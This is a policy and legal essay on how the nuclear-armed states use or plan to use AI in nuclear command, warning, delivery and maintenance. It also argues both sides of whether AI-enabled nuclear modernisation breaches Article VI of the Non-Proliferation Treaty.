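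In communications, software monitors radio, satellite and cable links and chooses a route for each message. In cyber defence, it looks for signs of intrusion in network traffic, then alerts an operator or blocks the traffic itself. It may have to block traffic faster than a person can react, so it is more likely to act alone here than at most other stages. It could miss an intruder, or it could block a genuine message because traffic on a damaged wartime network may look nothing like the peacetime traffic it was trained on.

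Delivery vehicles use their own sensors to navigate and steer. AI might help them recognise targets or evade defences. A bomber's crew can overrule a bad suggestion from AI, but nobody can correct a ballistic missile's error after launch. Precise guidance does not necessarily involve AI. Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), finds no explicit mention of AI in connection with the American Trident II missile, which uses the stars to correct its course, or the Minuteman III.

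In maintenance and stockpile work, engineers feed inspection photographs, sensor readings or simulation results into a model. It predicts which parts will fail or how a material will age, and the engineers decide what to repair or replace. The model may miss a defect or flag a sound part for replacement, but the work is slow enough for other people to check the result.

### The United States

In the descriptions of national programmes below, "deployed" means a system is in service. "Funded" means a government has signed a contract or committed money, and "announced" means a government or manufacturer has stated a plan. "Inferred" means outsiders have deduced the use of AI from a system's function or from related programmes.

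The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) puts the cost of modernising NC3 and early warning at $79 billion for 2025 to 2034, about half of all expected US spending on these systems. The work includes a $13 billion fleet of airborne command posts. According to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, a contractor is converting four Boeing 747s, and the first should reach its base in the early 2030s. The programme is funded, but new aircraft do not require machine learning. The wider change from 1980s equipment to digital systems matters more for AI, because models require data in a usable form.

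In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, said that incompatible data formats were holding the command back (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He also announced that it was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools for "complex, time-sensitive scenarios", with people in charge. A month later, he said that the command had nothing like the computer that controls American missiles in the film *WarGames*, and never would (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024, *STRATCOM Boss*).

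In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", as Saalman reports, so some of that gap evidently remained. Kimball quotes his successor, Richard Correll, telling the House a year later that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse vast streams of data. The command therefore uses some AI. But its mission also includes managing military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, so Correll's remark does not establish whether AI is used in warning, planning or the tools that a president would see.

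The best-documented example in early warning is FORGE, a ground system that processes data from missile-warning satellites. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, a Space Force article by Sodders, reports that FORGE takes in infrared data from old and new satellites and will later add data from ground radars. Space Operations Command accepted a major delivery of its software on 23 September 2025. The official announcement promises faster and more accurate processing but does not mention AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the new processing detects more and stealthier threats sooner. FORGE is deployed, but the evidence that it uses AI comes from a company with an interest in promoting its product. Space Systems Command awarded SciTec a $259 million contract in April 2025 to improve the underlying framework.

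The plan to add radar data could weaken dual phenomenology, the American practice of confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor. If one program eventually processed the data from both kinds, a fault in that program could affect both sets of data.

Saalman also collects evidence on bombers and warheads. Contractors have deployed drones to inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, and in 2023 the Air Force announced that it would fit the aircraft with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. The agency that maintains American warheads already uses AI in modelling and simulation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that up to 15,000 researchers at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. The use of AI in several NC3 radios and terminals is only inferred from the Air Force listing them as places where it could be used.

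### China and India

Saalman relies mainly on technical journals, news reports and company material for China and India, because neither government publishes much about its nuclear command system. Some of her conclusions go further than her evidence supports. For instance, in her summary she lists precision guidance in China's DF-26 missile as AI that the country has integrated, but in her detailed account she only explains how AI would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. The table therefore marks that use as inferred.

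| State | System | Reported use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DF-26 missile | Recognising moving ships | Inferred |
| China | H-6N and H-20 bombers | Combining sensor data and helping crews decide | Inferred |
| China | Air Force Early Warning Academy | Predicting the path of hypersonic glide vehicles | Announced as research |
| China | Jilin-1 commercial satellite | Identifying small objects in images | Deployed |
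| China | Military cyber-warning platform | Detecting threats to networks | Funded by a 2020 contract |
| China | China Academy of Engineering Physics, a weapons laboratory | Materials research and simulation | Research published; use on warheads inferred |
| India | Production of Agni and Prithvi missiles | Streamlining production | Deployed, according to the laboratory's director |
| India | Rafale aircraft | Processing images taken in flight | Deployed |
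| India | Control systems on nuclear-powered vessels | Monitoring and diagnosing equipment | Inferred |

The better-documented Chinese examples are satellites and networks that could serve any part of the armed forces. Claims about AI in China's nuclear-capable missiles and bombers are mostly inferences. China's submarine-launched missiles do not appear in the Chinese discussions of AI that Saalman found, but this is weak evidence that the missiles lack AI, because China publishes little about them.

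Even less is documented about India. A 2022 report from its Department of Defence Production describes a wide range of military uses for AI but never uses the word "nuclear", and Saalman found that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI adds that India has announced plans for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. These could monitor Pakistani or Chinese nuclear forces as well as disputed borders.

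### Russia

Russia's Perimeter system, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, is the usual example of a machine that could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If the sensors detected explosions and the General Staff did not respond, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving forces.

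By these accounts, Soviet designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic but kept the officers in the bunker. This kept humans in the loop, though they would have known very little about what was happening outside. The system ran on fixed rules and predated modern machine learning by decades. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, so it counts as deployed. Any use of machine learning in it is speculation. The most likely failure would be the sensors misreading some other disaster as an attack while communications were down.

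Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a torpedo on a long voyage has to navigate and avoid obstacles mostly by itself. That makes some autonomy almost certain, but the use of machine learning is again inferred. A person can authorise the launch, as with a ballistic missile, but a missile arrives within about half an hour. Poseidon might travel for a day or more while the political situation changes, and Russia might have no reliable way to call it back.

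Russia may also use AI in its air and missile defence. SIPRI cites a report that Russia is developing an AI control capability for the S-500, a system that can engage ballistic missiles.

### The United Kingdom and France

The British government's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promises to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of how the government uses AI in its strategic systems. This wording allows for AI in those systems but does not confirm that any of them use it. Saalman found no mention of AI on the Trident missile, which both British and American submarines carry. The United Kingdom's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) announced a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The web is intended for conventional war, and any connection to nuclear planning is an inference.

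The French defence ministry's 2019 report on AI listed intelligence, planning, cyber defence and maintenance among its priorities. A nuclear force needs all of these, but ministry-wide priorities do not show that any particular nuclear system uses AI. The closest link between French military AI and nuclear weapons is the Rafale, which carries France's air-launched nuclear missile. Thales, a partner of the aircraft's manufacturer, has developed AI for its targeting and reconnaissance pod. AI is deployed on the aircraft, but its use on nuclear missions is an inference.

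### Entanglement

Many of these systems also serve conventional forces. Specialists call this sharing of sensors, networks, bases or weapons "entanglement". AI that a government buys for a conventional war can therefore affect a nuclear decision, even if nobody meant it to.

FORGE, for example, first entered service with a centre that supports regional operations, and Sodders reports that by early 2027 it should also support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock national warning. The unit that operates American warning satellites and radars covers both attacks on the United States and missiles fired in regional wars, according to Space Operations Command. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, commanders accept more false reports in regional warning than in warning of an attack on the United States. If engineers tuned a model for regional warning and kept the same settings for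 national warning, it would raise too many alarms where a false alarm is most dangerous.

Command software can spread in the same way. PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027 to Move Beyond ‘Fragmented’* reports that the Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Palantir's Maven, an AI system that combines battlefield data and helps officers find targets. The money is part of a larger request for the combatant commands and other headquarters. Strategic Command is a combatant command, but the request does not show that its officers will use Maven for nuclear work.

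Some entanglement is deliberate. Cotton argued that superior AI would allow "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" and so strengthen deterrence. In the same speech he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", which suggests that Strategic Command also sees a problem. Kimball warns, for example, that a state might mistake a cyberattack on its conventional command network for an attack on its nuclear forces, or that badly configured conventional software might contribute to accidental nuclear use.

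Entanglement also affects the other side's forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States used AI to find and destroy DF-26 launchers that threatened its ships in a conventional war, Chinese commanders could not be sure that it was targeting only the conventionally armed ones. They would have to respond to what American forces could do, whatever the United States intended.

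A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would therefore leave much of this AI use unrestricted unless it also covered the systems that supply nuclear command with information.

### New capability or maintenance

The legal arguments about modernisation depend on whether AI adds to a nuclear force's capabilities or only maintains them. AI maintains a force if it helps a weapon or network keep performing to its original standard. It adds capability if it lets the force do something it could not do before, such as find a hidden launcher or draw up a new strike plan in minutes.

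Some uses of AI are easy to classify as either maintenance or added capability. Inspecting a bomber for damage, predicting when a part will wear out and protecting an existing network from intruders are mainly maintenance. A maintenance tool may make a few more bombers available on any given day, but it doesn't make them more capable. Surveillance that can follow mobile missiles or submarines adds capability, as would guidance that let a missile hit a moving ship, and Poseidon is a new weapon regardless of the software it uses.

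Stockpile work is harder to classify, because simulating whether an old warhead still works is maintenance, but similar methods can speed up the design of a new one. According to Saalman's summary, the US National Nuclear Security Administration's AI strategy covers both the surveillance of existing weapons and faster design and production.

AI also has mixed effects in planning and decision support. A program that displays existing options more clearly adds little, but one that lets a leader choose among new strikes during an attack changes how the country could fight. Similarly, upgrading a communications network to carry existing messages more reliably is maintenance, unless the upgrade also lets commanders send missiles new targets much faster.

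Early warning is the most difficult case, because FORGE is an improvement on the old system but may be no more than upkeep when measured against the threat. It replaces ageing software, so a budget official could reasonably call it renewal. But if it detects stealthier missiles sooner, as SciTec advertises, it does something the old software could not. Its defenders could reply that Russian and Chinese missiles have become harder to track, and that better software only restores the warning time the United States used to have.

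It seems better, at least to begin with, to compare each new system with the one it replaces. Outsiders can sometimes find out what the new system does that the old one did not, whereas almost any improvement can pass as maintenance when compared with a rival's latest weapon. Outsiders would still need to know what each new system does. The Congressional Budget Office's $79 billion for modernisation is a single total that does not show how much of the money will buy new capability.

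## The case that modernising with AI breaches Article VI

Campaigners who call nuclear modernisation unlawful mostly give little weight to the distinction between adding capability and maintaining it. In *The International Law Obligation to Pursue and Achieve Disarmament*, an interview for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, John Burroughs argues that even a programme meant only to maintain existing capabilities takes decades to plan and carry out and costs a great deal, which makes the state's promises to disarm hard to believe. On this view, a replacement missile that does exactly what the old one did is still a legal problem, and presumably so is the software that supports it.

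### Who calls modernisation unlawful

The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 mostly developing countries, is the largest group of governments to allege a breach. In the *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered on the first day of that year's Review Conference, the movement's NPT members objected to the modernisation of nuclear forces, newer warheads and nuclear sharing. They called the trend "a new nuclear-arms race and thus a clear violation of Article VI".

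Three days later, in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the same states called for a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons research, development and modernisation until the treaty banning nuclear tests comes into force. They could argue that this call is consistent with Article VI already forbidding modernisation, because governments often seek explicit bans on conduct they already consider unlawful, to leave less to argue about.

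Most delegations at the conference, including Ireland, the Holy See and Portugal, a NATO member, raised concerns about modernisation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). But raising concerns is weaker than alleging a breach. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Germany and Japan, wrote of "a new arms race" in its working paper and asked for Article VI to be carried out in full. *A Broken Bargain*, an article from the British security think tank BASIC, describes modernisation as a challenge to the treaty's credibility.

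Russia has accused France, a fellow nuclear-weapon state, of violating Article VI. France had told the conference that it was complying with its disarmament obligations, and had also confirmed an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. Russia objected to the increase in the number of weapons, and it is modernising its own forces.

### The argument in four steps

At its strongest, the case against modernising with AI runs as follows:

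1. Article VI requires negotiations to end the nuclear arms race, and states can race by improving their forces as well as by enlarging them.
2. A state that plans and pays for nuclear forces decades ahead shows that it does not intend to negotiate them away.
3. AI that speeds up targeting or response gives nuclear weapons a larger role, although the nuclear-weapon states promised in 2000 and 2010 to reduce that role.
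4. Good faith forbids a state to defeat the purpose of negotiations it has promised to pursue, and modernising with AI does so.

Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in full. Disarmament lawyers have argued for each of its general claims about arms races, long-term planning, the role of nuclear weapons and good faith, but they were thinking of warheads, missiles, submarines and aircraft. The application to AI is mostly an inference from their work.

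### The opinions written for CND

Christine Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu, international lawyers at the London School of Economics, set out the most detailed legal reasoning in two opinions for the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

Chinkin and Arimatsu gave the first legal opinion, CND's *Legality Under International Law of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Policy*, in April 2021. The British government had promised in 2010 to cut the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s, but in March 2021 it announced a ceiling of 260. They counted this as a rise of more than 40 per cent from the promised 180, though it is about 16 per cent from the earlier ceiling of 225.

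Chinkin and Arimatsu start from Article VIII of the NPT, under which Review Conferences examine whether the parties are realising the purposes of the preamble. They conclude that this brings the preamble into the binding part of the treaty. Because the preamble declares an intention to undertake effective measures towards disarmament, they read Article VI as requiring such measures, and in their view the United Kingdom's stockpile increase does the opposite. They also treat the commitments of 2000 and 2010 as agreements about how to apply Article VI, including the promise of a "diminishing role for nuclear weapons in security policies", with which the increase conflicts. They find that the United Kingdom has not undertaken disarmament negotiations in fifty years, and that a state does not act in good faith if it reaffirms its commitments and then disregards them at will. The UN Secretary-General's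 office had already described the increase as contrary to Article VI.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the preamble. Article VI obliges the parties to pursue negotiations on effective measures, and only the preamble mentions undertaking those measures. A clause about what conferences should review gives little basis for reading the preamble's wording into Article VI.

The second opinion concerned Britain's decision in June 2025 to buy twelve F-35A fighters, which can carry American B61-12 nuclear bombs. The government called the purchase "the biggest strengthening of the UK's nuclear posture in a generation". The aircraft would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. Three months earlier, the United Kingdom had said in a draft report to NPT parties that it was the only nuclear-weapon state with a single delivery system.

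In *Legality Under International Law of the United Kingdom's Purchase of US F35A*, an opinion dated September 2025, Chinkin and Arimatsu again found a breach. They repeated much of their earlier reasoning and added an argument based on the principle of irreversibility, which means, roughly, that a state should not undo the disarmament steps it has taken. The parties to the treaty agreed in 2000 that this principle should apply to nuclear disarmament, and they recommitted to it in 2010. The argument fits the F35A purchase well, because the purchase restores a nuclear role that the air force gave up in 1998. But Chinkin and Arimatsu also list "upgrading payloads" and investing in new delivery systems as breaches of the principle, and a state that upgrades a weapon it never gave up has not undone a disarmament step.

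In 2025 they also extended their account of good faith, writing that any unilateral action to advance a state's nuclear weapons capabilities, in quantity or quality, is inconsistent with the duty to negotiate. The 2021 opinion for CND does not include this statement. They present the claim as following from the case law on negotiations but cite no decision on that exact point.

Under the law of treaties, a breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, however small the violation. Other parties may then be able to suspend or end the treaty in their relations with the state that committed it. Few governments that value the NPT would want to do that, which may be one reason so many express concern instead of alleging a breach. Chinkin and Arimatsu did not expect the British government to accept their conclusions.

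### From warheads and aircraft to software

Neither opinion applies Article VI to AI. The 2021 opinion for CND discusses "emerging technologies" only as a future threat against which the United Kingdom might consider using nuclear weapons.

Much of the reasoning about warheads and aircraft does not apply to AI. Software does not enlarge a stockpile, and adding it usually does not reverse an earlier disarmament step, because no nuclear-weapon state has ever removed AI from its nuclear forces as a contribution to disarmament. A nuclear purpose is also harder to show, because armed forces buy much of their AI for general use and may connect it to nuclear planning later, or never. By contrast, Chinkin and Arimatsu stress that the government chose the F-35A over other models precisely because it can deliver nuclear bombs.

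A lawyer who wanted to extend the opinions to software would therefore have to rely mainly on Chinkin and Arimatsu's sentence about qualitative advances, which is the part of their reasoning that best fits AI but has the least authority behind it. The sentence would cover a program that let existing warheads threaten mobile launchers the state could not previously find, since that advances a nuclear capability on any sensible definition. It would not obviously cover a program that schedules inspections of old bombers. Chinkin and Arimatsu do not define "capabilities", so cases between these two remain open.

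### What these groups say about AI itself

The Non-Aligned Movement has come closest to calling AI integration unlawful. In the Ugandan statement, the Movement called modernisation a violation of Article VI and, seven paragraphs later, expressed grave concern about the expansion and modernisation of nuclear forces, "including" the integration of AI into NC3. The two passages can be read together to mean that AI integration is part of the violation, but the Movement did not draw that conclusion. It asked for full and effective human control until states eliminate the weapons.

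Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, asks for more. Its recommendations, in an earlier issue of its *NPT News in Review* (2026), include a halt to all modernisation and a demand that nuclear-armed states keep AI out of NC3 altogether. It bases the AI demand on the danger of miscalculation, escalation and loss of control, and does not connect it to Article VI. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (LCNP), an American group for which Burroughs has long written, makes a similar argument, about safety and governance. Its *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT* warns that states are deploying AI faster than anyone can show it to be safe.

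Governments at the 2026 conference also argued mostly from risk. Thailand, for example, called integrating AI in nuclear systems "a gamble humanity cannot afford". The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* says that policy and academic debate about new technologies is fixated on escalation. That focus may be why the legal argument has developed so little.

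### Improvement as well as numbers

The claim that states can race in quality is the easiest to defend. The Marshall Islands argued for it at length in its case against the United Kingdom. Truthdig's *NGOs Break the Impasse on Disarmament* quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that "States are engaged in a qualitative arms race". Motive also matters, and the European Leadership Network (2025) reports that the nuclear-weapon states are considering AI partly to avoid falling behind their adversaries, which fairly describes why states race. It also mentions ageing equipment and the ordinary benefits of new technology, which could motivate a state even without a rival.

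But Article VI requires the parties to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race, and it does not forbid them to upgrade their weapons in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union kept Mexico's proposed list of specific measures out of the article.

Campaigners can concede this and still allege a breach, if their complaint is that states upgrade their forces and fail to negotiate. A state could then lawfully make an improvement during serious talks on limiting improvements, while a state that refused to discuss limits might breach Article VI by making the same one. This argument is easier to defend than the Non-Aligned Movement's flat statement that the trend violates Article VI, but it depends heavily on the record of negotiation.

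### Planning for decades

Burroughs argues in the interview for ICAN that modernisation programmes divert public resources into maintaining the status quo. He says a state that meant to disarm would be building "disarmament infrastructures", meaning well-funded agencies that work on abolishing nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom told the 2026 conference that it would go on creating the conditions for disarmament "when the security circumstances allow". It has also committed more than £15 billion to its nuclear forces, which suggests that it does not expect those circumstances soon. However, Burroughs wrote in *Trump's Nuclear Posture Review*, a 2018 briefing for The Simons Foundation, that Article VI binds the United States "regardless of geopolitical circumstances".

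Intention is hard to prove, however. A government may sincerely want an agreement and still prepare for the talks to fail. Ford (2010), in *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, treats British compliance as an empirical question about whether the country was pursuing talks. He thought it was, and pointed out that the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, had called in 2007 for negotiations to follow the START treaty between the United States and Russia. Parliament had voted that March to renew the Trident submarine force, so the British government was calling for talks and planning for decades of nuclear forces in the same year.

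To judge a government's intention, a court could ask whether it had ever offered to cut the programme in return for cuts by others, or had refused to negotiate over it. That would be better evidence than the programme's length. At the 2026 conference, for instance, China ruled out joining any negotiations "aimed at curtailing China's national defense capabilities", and a refusal that broad is stronger evidence of intention than a budget.

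AI adds little to this part of the case. Armed forces can replace software every few years, so a new machine-learning tool is much weaker evidence of a state's plans for 2060 than a new submarine is.

### A larger role for nuclear weapons

In *Nuclear Abolition or Extinction*, a talk outside the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, Burroughs (2026) said that the world would be much closer to eliminating nuclear weapons if the nuclear-weapon states had kept their promises, including their promise to reduce the weapons' role. He did not mention AI, but his point could extend to it. Adaptive targeting, which Kimball describes, could let a leader choose among newly generated nuclear strikes during an attack. Faster warning could make launch on warning more practical. In both cases the state could use nuclear weapons in situations where it previously could not, or could use them sooner.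 General Cotton's argument that AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities is useful evidence because he commanded the forces concerned.

A defender of these tools would reply that a country's leaders decide what its nuclear weapons are for, and that a faster computer does not change their policy. Better warning might give a president more time to wait. The promises of 2000 and 2010 may also not be binding, as Hayashi argues.

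Policy and capability are hard to separate in practice. Officers write plans around what their systems can do, and an adversary has to prepare for those capabilities whatever the official policy is. The policies are also changing. In the Indonesian statement, the Non-Aligned Movement complained that all five nuclear-weapon states had increased the importance of nuclear weapons in their doctrines. Still, a complainant would need to show that a particular tool had changed a plan or a posture, and governments keep nearly all such evidence secret.

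### Defeating the purpose of negotiations

*Article VI Versus Declared Nuclear Policies* (Burroughs, 2000) begins its account of good faith with American labour law. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can violate the duty to bargain by changing pay and conditions on its own while negotiating over them, even if it sincerely wants an agreement. A similar rule for Article VI would remove the need to prove a government's intentions. But an American employer may usually impose its last offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock, and a labour board can decide whether they have. The NPT has no such board, and the *Lake Lanoux* decision weighs against such a rule.

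Disarmament lawyers also differ on how much harm to the negotiations counts as a breach. Chinkin and Arimatsu quote the international lawyer Guy Goodwin-Gill, who looks for acts and omissions that together make it "remote or impossible" for a state to fulfil its obligations. The legal summary published with Burroughs's interview by ICAN uses a lower standard, which rules out activities that make disarmament "less likely". Almost any military improvement, including a better conventional missile, makes disarmament a little less likely, so this standard seems to prohibit far too much. Very few pieces of software could meet Goodwin-Gill's standard alone, although a whole programme of AI integration might.

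Software is also easier to reverse than most weapons programmes. A government can switch off a targeting model within hours but may need years to dismantle a fleet of submarines. This makes it harder to argue that installing the model makes disarmament unachievable.

Switching the AI off would not undo everything, though. The command may have reassigned the analysts who used to do the work, and its war plans may depend on the model's speed. Rivals would probably not see the change, so they would have little reason to give up whatever they had built in response. This argument is strong for AI that a state has built into its plans and staffing, but weak for a stand-alone tool that officers could easily stop using.

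### The most and least exposed uses

The argument is strongest against a system that would launch a retaliatory strike automatically, because it would give nuclear weapons a role that no leader had approved at the time. Jill Hruby, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, calls this use of AI highly risky and says states should avoid it. No state is known to have built such a system with machine learning.

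Among the uses that states are more likely to adopt, the case for a breach is strongest against AI that finds mobile launchers or submarines for nuclear targeting and AI that plans new nuclear strikes during a war. Both add capability, give rivals a reason to respond, and arguably enlarge the role of nuclear weapons. A new delivery vehicle such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo could also be challenged under Article VI, but the objection would apply whether or not it used AI.

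Early warning and decision support fall in the middle. Hruby rates AI in decision support as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though she wants more technical research and more study of its effects on stability. A lawyer could accept her assessment and still object to a tool that gave a president more nuclear options in less time. A tool that mainly helped the president recognise a false alarm would be much easier to defend.

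The uses least open to the charge of breach are maintenance, reliable communications and cyber defence. Experts interviewed by War on the Rocks (2026) reported that nuclear AI had become a lower priority at the US Department of Defense, but that work continued in areas such as the cyber security of NC3. Burroughs's objection to decades of upkeep could extend to cyber defence, which helps to keep an arsenal usable. However, a lawyer who called cyber defence a breach would have to argue that a state may possess nuclear weapons while it negotiates but may not protect them from hackers.

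## The case that modernising with AI is compatible with Article VI

The nuclear-weapon states accept that Article VI binds them. At the 2026 Review Conference on 29 April, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, said that all nuclear-weapon states must negotiate in good faith on arms control and disarmament (Yeaw, 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). In a second speech there two days later, he called the article "unambiguous" and said the duty was "not an aspiration". He then defended American modernisation as "primarily designed to replace aging systems".

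Officials have said much less about how AI fits into this defence. A full version has to combine official statements, the work of sympathetic scholars and technical writing on AI that does not mention the treaty. It would run roughly like this:

1. Article VI obliges states to negotiate. It does not forbid a nuclear-weapon state to keep or renew its weapons until the talks succeed.
2. The duty binds every party, and the treaty links disarmament to the easing of international tension. No state has to disarm alone, whatever its rivals are building.
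3. The United States and Russia got rid of most of their Cold War weapons while they went on modernising, so modernisation does not prevent disarmament.
4. As long as a state has nuclear weapons, an unreliable command system is a danger to everyone, and the state is right to replace it.
5. AI can improve warning, find faults and keep communications open. That could give leaders more time, make them less dependent on launch on warning and let them manage with fewer weapons.

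Even if all five points are right, a government that refused to negotiate would still be in breach.

### What the treaty leaves out

Article II forbids the non-nuclear-weapon states from manufacturing nuclear weapons, but no article bans the nuclear-weapon states from doing so. The preamble expresses a wish to ease tension "in order to facilitate the cessation of the manufacture of nuclear weapons". Governments that hoped to end manufacture later presumably expected it to continue in the meantime.

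General international law also supports this position. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. A defender of modernisation can therefore ask critics to identify a rule the state has accepted that forbids modernising with AI.

Whether new software is compatible with Article VI also depends on what "disarmament" means. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby defines it, for his own analysis, as a net and verifiable reduction in the number and total explosive power of the world's warheads. On that definition, a new program in a warning centre does not affect disarmament, because it changes neither the number of warheads nor their explosive power.

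The usual answer is that Article VI also covers the arms race, which improvements can prolong. Yeaw's wording avoids this objection. On 29 April he spoke of negotiating "to avoid an arms race", although the treaty refers to ending one, and his summary of Article VI on 1 May left out the arms race.

Still, on the text of Article VI alone, the defenders seem to be right that modernisation is not automatically a breach. In 2026, critics failed to get agreement on even a political criticism of it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft of the outcome document criticised the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, but the fourth revision did not. The conference adopted no version, so the nuclear-weapon states cannot cite the deletion as agreement with their reading either.

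### The view that security conditions come first

All five nuclear-weapon states have linked disarmament to security. In January 2022 they jointly said they wanted to create "a security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament". Boothby notes that Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. In May 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026) made the link again, blaming changes in international security for worsening the prospects for disarmament.

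The fullest official version of this view is the US initiative "Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament" (CEND). Evans (2020), in *Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND)*, traces it to a March 2018 speech by Christopher Ford, who had set out the narrow reading of Article VI and was by then an assistant secretary of state. A US working paper that April argued that focusing on arsenal cuts and immediate abolition would achieve little unless governments also dealt with the security concerns that lead states to keep nuclear weapons.

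The paper listed several tasks for governments: dealing with the instability that the United States attributed to Russian and Chinese weapons programmes, building trust through dialogue, preventing further proliferation, and maintaining an effective deterrent throughout the disarmament process. The last task amounts to a case for modernisation, because the process will be long and the weapons will wear out before it ends.

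To support this argument, Ford told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2019 that the large reductions after the Cold War had resulted from the easing of tension rather than causing it. He also relied on the treaty preamble's reference to easing tension and strengthening trust.

The United States first called the initiative "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament", and some governments feared that "conditions" meant new preconditions. Andrea Thompson, a US under secretary of state, assured a General Assembly committee in October 2018 that the word described only the state of the security environment. By early 2019 the United States had changed the name but made few other changes. More than 40 states attended the first meeting in Washington, including all five nuclear-weapon states as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. They discussed what leads states to acquire or add nuclear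 weapons, the role of multilateral institutions, and interim steps to reduce nuclear risk.

The United States presented CEND as an example of its pursuit of "effective measures" under Article VI. Ford had argued in 2007 that steps to ease the tensions behind arms races can qualify. Evans suggests that observers can judge a new initiative only by its potential, because its effectiveness is clear only in hindsight. The hindsight now available is discouraging. Seven years after CEND's first meeting, Yeaw told the Review Conference that the conference was taking place in "a time of undeniable crisis". It would be unfair to blame a discussion group for the crisis, but the United States can hardly cite CEND as a measure that worked.

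Waiting for better conditions could also postpone disarmament talks indefinitely. Kulacki (2026), in *Nuclear Injustice in New York*, points out that all nine nuclear-armed states are still investing in their arsenals and asks how much longer the others should wait. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that the Non-Aligned Movement makes a legal version of this argument. When its members gave up nuclear weapons, they did not agree that the great powers could put off disarming until they felt secure enough.

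Yeaw blames China and Russia for the state of the world, and the Chinese delegation blames "a certain nuclear superpower". Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete (2026), in *Outcome Pending Negotiations*, a paper funded by NATO's International Staff, regard Russian nuclear threats and the growth of China's arsenal as the fundamental drivers of instability. They may be right about who has done most to cause it. But if each country's new weapons are part of the conditions that justify the next country's, conditions will not improve for anyone. States have also not always waited for better conditions before reaching agreements. Mattelaer and colleagues themselves describe the NPT as a bargain that adversaries struck during the Cold War.

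The argument survives these objections in a more modest form, in which security conditions affect what negotiators can achieve but do not excuse them from trying. Yeaw made this point in April when he said that the crisis was "not an excuse for inaction". This version also protects a state whose rivals will not talk, because one government cannot negotiate alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, China's disarmament director said that his country had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks proposed by the United States, which he saw as a way to shift responsibility for disarmament to others.

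A government that declines to begin talks until tension eases is in a much weaker position, because Article VI makes no such exception. Russia came close to doing this after the conference, when its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for a strategic dialogue that could include arms control were "fundamentally lacking".

### The American closing remark in 2026

Rauf reports that the US put its position much more bluntly in its closing statement on 22 May, the last day of the conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". He calls this a deliberate political declaration that inverts the treaty's structure.

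The United Nations' published material does not confirm the quotation. Its press summary of the closing meeting covers the American remarks at some length, mostly on Iran, but does not include the sentence. The summary is not an official record, so its writers may have left the sentence out. The United Nations' transcript page for the meeting, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), has no transcript. The exact wording therefore depends on Rauf's account.

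Even if the quotation is accurate, it is a poor guide to the American legal position. Yeaw had told the same conference that negotiating on disarmament was an obligation. Two days after the conference ended, according to TASS (2026), a State Department spokesman said the United States remained firmly committed to the treaty's three pillars, naming nuclear disarmament first.

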